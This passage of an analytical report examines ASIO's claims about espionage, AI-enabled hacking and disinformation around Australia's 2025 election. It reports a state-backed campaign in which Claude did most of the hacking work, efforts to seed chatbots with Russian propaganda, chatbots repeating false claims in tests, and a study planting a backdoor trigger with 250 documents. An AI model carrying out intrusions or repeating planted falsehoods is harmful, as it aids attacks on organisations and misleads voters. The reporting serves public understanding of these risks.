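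Austin (2026), an adjunct professor at the Australia-China Relations Institute in Sydney, focused on ASIO's priorities. He added the stolen intellectual property to the insider losses and got A$2.8 billion, which he said was just over 0.001 per cent of Australia's economic output. The correct figure is about 0.1 per cent, a hundred times more but still small. Austin argued that commercial espionage might deserve less of ASIO's attention, especially after the Bondi attack, and that companies should usually protect their own intellectual property. He wanted ASIO to keep giving the highest priority to spying against political, military and intelligence targets. The cost of such spying may be impossible to measure. Separating the two kinds of espionage is difficult in practice, since the blueprints stolen from the defence contractor were both a company's property and defence technology.

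The government answered briefly in Tony Burke's *ABC News Breakfast interview* (2025). Asked how accurate the figure could be, Burke replied that ASIO and the institute "go pretty deep into this", that any such estimate would miss some numbers, and that Australia's actions had saved tens of billions more. His reply addresses the possibility that the figure is too low, but the critics' main concern was that it was too high or could not be checked.

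The study is best treated as a rough indication that espionage costs Australia billions of dollars a year, mostly in precautions. It is too imprecise to show whether the cost is rising. It would also be a poor way to measure the effect of AI, because the business survey behind its hacking estimates covers the year to June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

### AI as a target and a tool

Burgess had predicted that foreign states would want their rivals' AI technology, but none of the thefts that journalists reported from the Hawke Lecture was of AI technology. The cost study does not provide an example either. Its Australian case studies include a university that lost personal data and a mining company that lost information about price negotiations. Its estimates sort losses by industry or research purpose, with no separate category for AI, so they would not reveal a theft of AI. An AI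 company could have been among the victims without anyone outside ASIO knowing.

Burgess said more about AI as a tool on 12 November 2025, in a speech to a forum held by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the corporate regulator. The speech prompted McKay to write that AI was fuelling espionage. *‘Everything, Everywhere, All at Once’* (Dougherty, 2025) quotes the speech at greater length, and the sentence about AI in the quoted text concerns only sabotage. Burgess said advances in technology, "including artificial intelligence", together with hacking tools for sale or hire online, made it easy for regimes to get what they needed. He expected cyber-enabled sabotage to become a greater threat over the next five years.

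In that passage, Burgess described AI as one of several things making sabotage easier, and he was more worried about foreign states' intentions. He said they had been building the capability for decades and that some were now more likely to use it. This suggests AI might make the most difference to countries with weaker hacking services, since the strongest could already do a great deal of damage without it.

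His examples were two groups of hackers that he said worked for China's intelligence services and military. Salt Typhoon had penetrated American telecommunications networks to spy on communications, and had been probing Australian networks too. Volt Typhoon had got into American critical infrastructure to prepare for possible sabotage, and Burgess said Chinese hackers had been probing Australia's infrastructure as well. Spying and sabotage overlap, because an intruder who has mapped a network and can stay there undetected may steal from it or shut it down. Probing a network does not mean getting into it, but by June 2026 Burgess was describing state hackers inside the network of an Australian infrastructure provider, though he did not name their country.

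China's foreign ministry responded the same day. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused Burgess of "smearing China, spreading disinformation, and provoking confrontation" and said China had protested formally to Australia, according to the state-run China Daily (Zhao, 2025). The article mistook Burgess for the head of ASIC. Australian and American agencies had already published joint technical advisories about both groups, so the accusation against them does not depend on Burgess alone. His speech gave no evidence for the probing of Australian networks beyond ASIO's own statement.

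### Hacking campaigns run by AI

The next day, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published much better evidence of AI-enabled espionage. It reported that hackers it believed with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations around the world, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers, banks and government agencies. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, but Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, from examining networks to sorting through stolen data. The hackers succeeded in only a small number of cases, and Claude's reports to them sometimes listed passwords that did not work or secrets that were already public.

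This went further than anything Burgess had described in public. In 2024 he predicted that AI would help adversaries search for weaknesses, but in the operation Anthropic reported, AI carried out most of the attack, which means a few people could attack many more organisations at once. Anthropic did not name the victims, so its report does not establish that any of them were Australian. The report is also a company's account of the misuse of its own product, but Anthropic could see what the hackers asked Claude to do, which is more direct evidence than investigators usually get from a hacked network.

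The Australian Department of Defence's *Annual Cyber Threat Report highlights persistent threat to individuals* (2025) listed the aims of state hackers as espionage, the theft of sensitive data and preparation for disruptive attacks. A year later, the Australian Signals Directorate's threat report of October 2026 attributed faster attacks to AI. That speed leaves a company less time to repair a software flaw before somebody uses it to get in.

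In Burgess's cases, AI would have been little help to the academic in the laboratory or the visitor who wanted a fruit tree, but it could make attacks like those on the exporter and the law firm much cheaper. Hacking accounted for about three-quarters of the losses itemised in the cost study, based on its upper estimates. If AI does increase the theft of Australian technology, the increase is most likely to come through hacking.

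## AI-generated content and the 2025 federal election

Australians voted in a federal election on 3 May 2025, ten weeks after Burgess devoted his annual speech to the future. The election was an early chance to see whether foreign governments would use AI-generated disinformation against Australia. The clearest foreign attempt journalists found was a pro-Russian website with almost no readers, which mostly copied material people had written elsewhere.

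### What Burgess said before the vote

Burgess discussed AI and the election in separate parts of his February 2025 speech. In the part on ASIO's outlook to 2030, he said AI would enable disinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake audio, images or video) that could promote false narratives, undermine factual information and "erode trust in institutions", but he gave no example.

Much later in the speech, Burgess said he expected the election to take place amid weakened trust, misinformation, politically motivated violence and attempts at foreign interference. He said a foreign regime might pressure diaspora groups, direct foreign-language newspapers or spread disinformation on social media. If one did, he said, "we will know. And we will act."

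AI is not on that list, although Burgess allowed for other tactics "sometimes seen overseas". He did not predict an AI-driven attack on the vote, so the lack of one does not prove him wrong. His promise to know about any meddling was bolder, since he had said earlier in the speech that ASIO was "not all seeing and all knowing". Outsiders cannot check whether he kept that promise, because they would not hear about an operation that ASIO missed.

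In October 2024, a Senate committee on AI looked at that year's overseas elections and thought it "a near certainty" that misinformation would affect Australia's next election, Information Age reported. But the ban the committee suggested was for the 2028 election, not the 2025 one.

### Who protects an election, and what the law allowed

The Australian Electoral Commission (AEC) runs federal elections with paper ballots, so a deepfake can mislead voters but cannot alter the count. Burgess said ASIO had set up specialist teams to work with the AEC, which he called "business as usual". Both also work with the Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce, in which the AEC, police, intelligence agencies and government departments share information. None of these bodies is responsible for deciding whether a campaign claim is true.

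Federal law did not ban AI-generated political content in 2025. It required political advertisers to state who had authorised their material, and it prohibited anyone from publishing material likely to mislead people about how to cast a vote. A fake video that gave false instructions for filling in a ballot could therefore break electoral law, but one in which a party leader announced an invented policy generally would not. If a foreign government had secretly commissioned either video, the foreign interference laws could apply, whether or not it was made with AI.

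Late in 2024 the federal government proposed giving the communications regulator new powers over online misinformation, but withdrew the bill after the Coalition (then the opposition), the Greens and some independents refused to support it. According to Shvets and Scherer, some of these opponents feared censorship. In March 2026 the New South Wales government introduced a ban on publishing deepfakes during state election periods, and other jurisdictions have their own laws on political deepfakes. NSW Parliament's *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW* records a debate over whether the state ban is consistent with the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's Constitution, a question that would also arise for a federal ban.

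### Pravda Australia

On election day, Lavoipierre and Workman (2025) reported in *Pro-Russian influence operation targeting Australia in lead-up to election* that a site called Pravda Australia had been publishing pro-Russian material since November 2024. The site looks like a news service and belongs to a network of roughly 180 largely automated sites. Its output rose sharply in mid-March, two weeks before the government called the election, to as many as 155 stories a day. By election day it had published more than 6,300 stories, about 40 per cent of them focused on Australia.

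The vast majority were word-for-word copies of Russian propaganda stories or posts on the messaging app Telegram. About a quarter came from Simeon Boikov, a pro-Kremlin influencer who had lived in the Russian consulate in Sydney since January 2023 to avoid arrest over an alleged assault. Boikov had about 89,000 followers and said he did not know that the site was copying him. Almost one in six came from another channel, which often carried far-right views. Lavoipierre and Workman had no evidence that its owner knew about the copying. The operators were foreign, but they took much of their content from an Australian resident and needed little AI to copy it.

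An AEC spokesperson said traffic to the site was "very low". Fewer than ten accounts subscribed to its Telegram channel, and fewer than ten posts on X had linked to it in the previous month.

Some analysts think the site was aimed at chatbots. A chatbot can pick up a false claim from the web text it is trained on or from a web search it runs to answer a question. Developers may filter out a known Russian propaganda outlet but miss an unfamiliar site that copies it. In January 2025, John Dougan, a former deputy sheriff from Florida who makes propaganda in Moscow, said propagandists should "train AI models" on Russian views, and boasted that his websites had already "infected" about 35 per cent of the world's AI.

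Dougan has strong reason to exaggerate. Guillaume Kuster, whose Finnish company CheckFirst has investigated the network, was more careful. He told Shvets and Scherer that researchers had shown that chatbots repeated some of the network's content, but could not conclude that its operators had built it to influence chatbots. CheckFirst also found nearly 2,000 links to the network's sites on Wikipedia.

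### Whether chatbots repeated the propaganda

NewsGuard, an American company that tracks false claims online, tested ten chatbots for the ABC in mid-March. It put ten false claims about Australia to each one, as a neutral question, a leading question and a request to produce false material. Of the 300 answers, 50 contained false information, 233 corrected the claim and 17 gave no information. Other tests produced very different results.

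| Test | Chatbots | Subject | Answers repeating falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* | 10 | Claims spread by the Pravda network | 33% |
| NewsGuard's test for the ABC | 10 | False claims about Australia | 17% |
| Academic audit cited by UTS (2025) | 4 | Narratives linked to the Kremlin | 5% |

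The 17 per cent figure probably overstates the risk to a curious voter. A third of the prompts imitated someone trying to produce propaganda, and the chatbots did worst on those. McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard compared the result to fact-checkers being wrong 16 per cent of the time, but the comparison is flawed because fact-checkers are not asked to write falsehoods.

NewsGuard's test also cannot show what Pravda Australia achieved. The researchers ran it before they knew about the site, just as its output was rising. A chatbot could also have picked up the claims they chose, such as one that wind farms cause drought, from many other sources where they were already circulating. The ABC's smaller test near the end of the campaign is more relevant. The site had been publishing heavily for weeks by then, but the rate of false answers had not significantly increased. Two chatbots did suggest that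 a non-existent "Australian Muslim Party" was real, and one explained why its founders had set it up. An invented party is a difficult test because a chatbot will find little accurate writing about it.

Alena Radina, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), was sceptical of the idea. Radina asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot about the war in Ukraine and gave them two of NewsGuard's prompts. Both dismissed the false claims without citing a Pravda site. Radina called this test anecdotal and pointed to the academic audit, in which 8 per cent of answers referred to Kremlin-linked sites, including some that did not repeat disinformation.

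The results depend heavily on which questions the researchers asked, and they describe chatbots from 2025, which AI companies have since replaced. None of the tests measured whether a false answer changed anybody's vote.

### What officials found

The taskforce identified no foreign interference in the election, according to AAP's *Poisoned chatbots, foreign actors could taint election*. It knew about Pravda Australia, so presumably it either had not tied the site to a foreign government or judged the activity too slight to count. Devon Whittle of Global Shield Australia, an advocacy group, told the parliamentary inquiry into the election that Russia had seeded the internet with material about Australia, but that this had no apparent direct effect. Whittle warned that this could change, citing a study in which 250 documents were enough to influence a language model.

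That study was probably an October 2025 experiment in which Anthropic and British researchers used 250 documents to make models produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase. Getting a chatbot to present a political falsehood as true would be a different task, because the model would also have learned from many accurate documents on the subject.

The taskforce's finding does not rule out interference. The published figures on reach cover one website, its Telegram channel and links on X, but not WeChat or other Chinese-language platforms. Pressure on diaspora communities, the first tactic on Burgess's list, would be harder for outsiders to see on those platforms.

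Most of the trouble that officials documented was domestic and had little to do with AI. The Australian Federal Police opened 15 investigations into possible electoral offences, four of which led to charges, mostly over threatening behaviour. UMSU, the University of Melbourne's student union, reported that the AEC recorded more than 2,200 complaints about campaigners' behaviour, advertising and postal voting. In June 2026 the inquiry made 13 recommendations in an interim report that focused on conduct at polling places. The Daily Aus' *Federal Election inquiry finds some voters felt ‘harassed'* reported that Coalition members called the inquiry a "hyperpartisan witch hunt". The Southern Wire (2026) noted that the committee wanted more work on generative AI in electoral material before its final report, due that November.

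### Foreign pages that want clicks

Much more AI-generated material about Australian politicians came to light after the election. In March 2026, RMIT's *The Repost #10* described an ABC investigation of 14 foreign-run Facebook accounts that shared misleading and AI-generated images. The journalists analysed about 370 images from one week, and more than half featured Pauline Hanson, leader of the right-wing party One Nation. AAP's *The fake political news pages fooling countless Aussies* described Facebook pages with names such as The Australian and Australia Times that aimed AI-generated stories at hundreds of thousands of users several times a day.

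Some of these pages were run from Vietnam. AAP's *Vietnam disinformation pages masquerade as Australian news sites* described a post with a fabricated quotation in which Hanson demanded that another senator, Fatima Payman, repay $75 million. The post attracted more than 600 comments, at least one of which thanked Hanson for exposing Payman. That was far more visible engagement than the taskforce could find for Pravda Australia.

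These pages fit Burgess's description of AI-enabled falsehoods, but they meet the definition of foreign interference only if a government is behind them. The Star's *'Industrial' clickbait disinformation targets Australian politics* (2026) treated the Vietnamese pages as a clickbait business that profits from angry readers of any political persuasion. A Vietnamese law requiring companies to label AI-generated content came into force in March 2026, only weeks after a new page, AU News Today, began publishing similar material.

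The Lowy Institute's *Hostile influence peddling, slopaganda style* argued in September 2026 that the line between commercial AI content and state propaganda was blurring. A foreign government could imitate AI clickbait pages or pay their owners, and a reader would see no difference. By November the foreign minister, Penny Wong, was warning that AI made foreign interference faster and cheaper, according to Information Age's *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns* (2026). That is plausible, but the clickbait pages show only that the tools are cheap, not that a government has used them against Australia.

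### The Lowy Lecture

Burgess returned to disinformation in the Lowy Lecture on 4 November 2025, six months after the vote. He said three groups were damaging Australian society. The "aggrieved" were angry individuals, the "opportunistic" were extremist organisations that exploited their anger, and the "cunning" were foreign states that tried to make divisions worse. According to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Australia Is Facing Unprecedented Foreign Threats* (2025), he said the internet incubated grievances, social media accelerated them and AI exacerbated them. He spent less than a minute on all three technologies, according to the Lowy Institute's timings.

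Burgess spent longer on the pro-Russian influencers whom ASIO had linked to an overseas media outlet. They justified the invasion of Ukraine, condemned Australia's support for Kyiv, and posted "vitriolic, polarising commentary" on anti-immigration protests and pro-Palestinian marches (Grattan, 2025, *ASIO boss warns of ‘realistic possibility’ foreign government could attempt to kill*). He called them "state-sanctioned trolls" and said they hid their connection to Moscow, but he did not say they used AI. Greene reported in *ASIO* that the agency planned to ask the police whether the influencers had broken any law.

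Burgess also gave the example of terrorist propaganda circulating in Australia's region. ASIO and its partners suspected that a hostile state had made it and passed it off as the work of a transnational terrorist group, presumably to encourage violence and destabilise governments. Generative AI would suit that task, but Burgess did not say how the state had made the material.

Burgess also said foreign efforts to divide Australians had only "limited traction". Arab News' *Australian spy chief says ‘state sanctioned trolls’ sowing social discord* (2025) reported that he credited the welfare system, a growing economy and compulsory voting. Compulsory voting offers some protection against campaigns to keep people from voting, but it does not stop a deepfake from changing how they vote. Burgess put much of the responsibility on people, who create the content and decide whether to act on it.

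In the June 2026 speech that Gunaratna reproduced, Burgess mentioned "attempts to manipulate our democracy" among the operations he could not discuss. He gave no country, date or method. The phrase could refer to online propaganda or to a spy cultivating a politician. It does not contradict the taskforce's finding about the federal election a year earlier.

### Whether social cohesion is ASIO's business

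The Lowy Lecture drew an objection about ASIO's remit. In it, Burgess conceded that fractured cohesion was "not one of the specific matters" ASIO could investigate and assess. Sutton (2025), in *From spy chief to sociologist*, counted 18 uses of "cohesion" in the lecture, against four in the February 2025 assessment and none in the 2024 one. Pearls and Irritations' *ASIO’s Mike Burgess and a lust for the limelight* went further, warning that security services' concern with cohesion can easily become "social repression".

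Burgess raises the subject because division contributes to threats ASIO must investigate, such as communal violence and foreign interference, but ASIO can do little about what causes division. "You cannot spy your way to greater cohesion," he said in the lecture. He wants schools, health services, technology companies and the public to do more. In June 2026 he admitted that urging Australians to give each other a "fair go" was "not traditional territory for a spy chief", but argued that it would make violence less likely.

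This is a reasonable answer to the legal objection. The ASIO Act limits what ASIO can investigate, and a speech about civility does not give its officers power to investigate someone for being rude. His critics have a stronger case on the evidence. Burgess said social cohesion was eroding and trust in institutions declining, and these claims can be checked, unlike claims about secret operations. Sutton cited a Scanlon Foundation survey in which most measures of cohesion had been fairly stable for one or two years and trust in government had risen from 2024 to 2025. Survey averages could still hide a growing danger from a small minority. The Bondi attack a month after the lecture showed how much harm two people can do, but it did not show that national cohesion had declined.

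Burgess's comments on truth raise a similar concern, because a security service that judged political claims could end up policing opinion. ASIO's power over foreign interference depends on a foreign government's involvement, and a post does not have to be false to count as interference. Australians who sincerely repeat a Russian argument are taking part in politics, but posting the same words on secret orders from Moscow may be a crime. The case against the influencers therefore depends heavily on whether Moscow instructed them, which Burgess described only as "likely".
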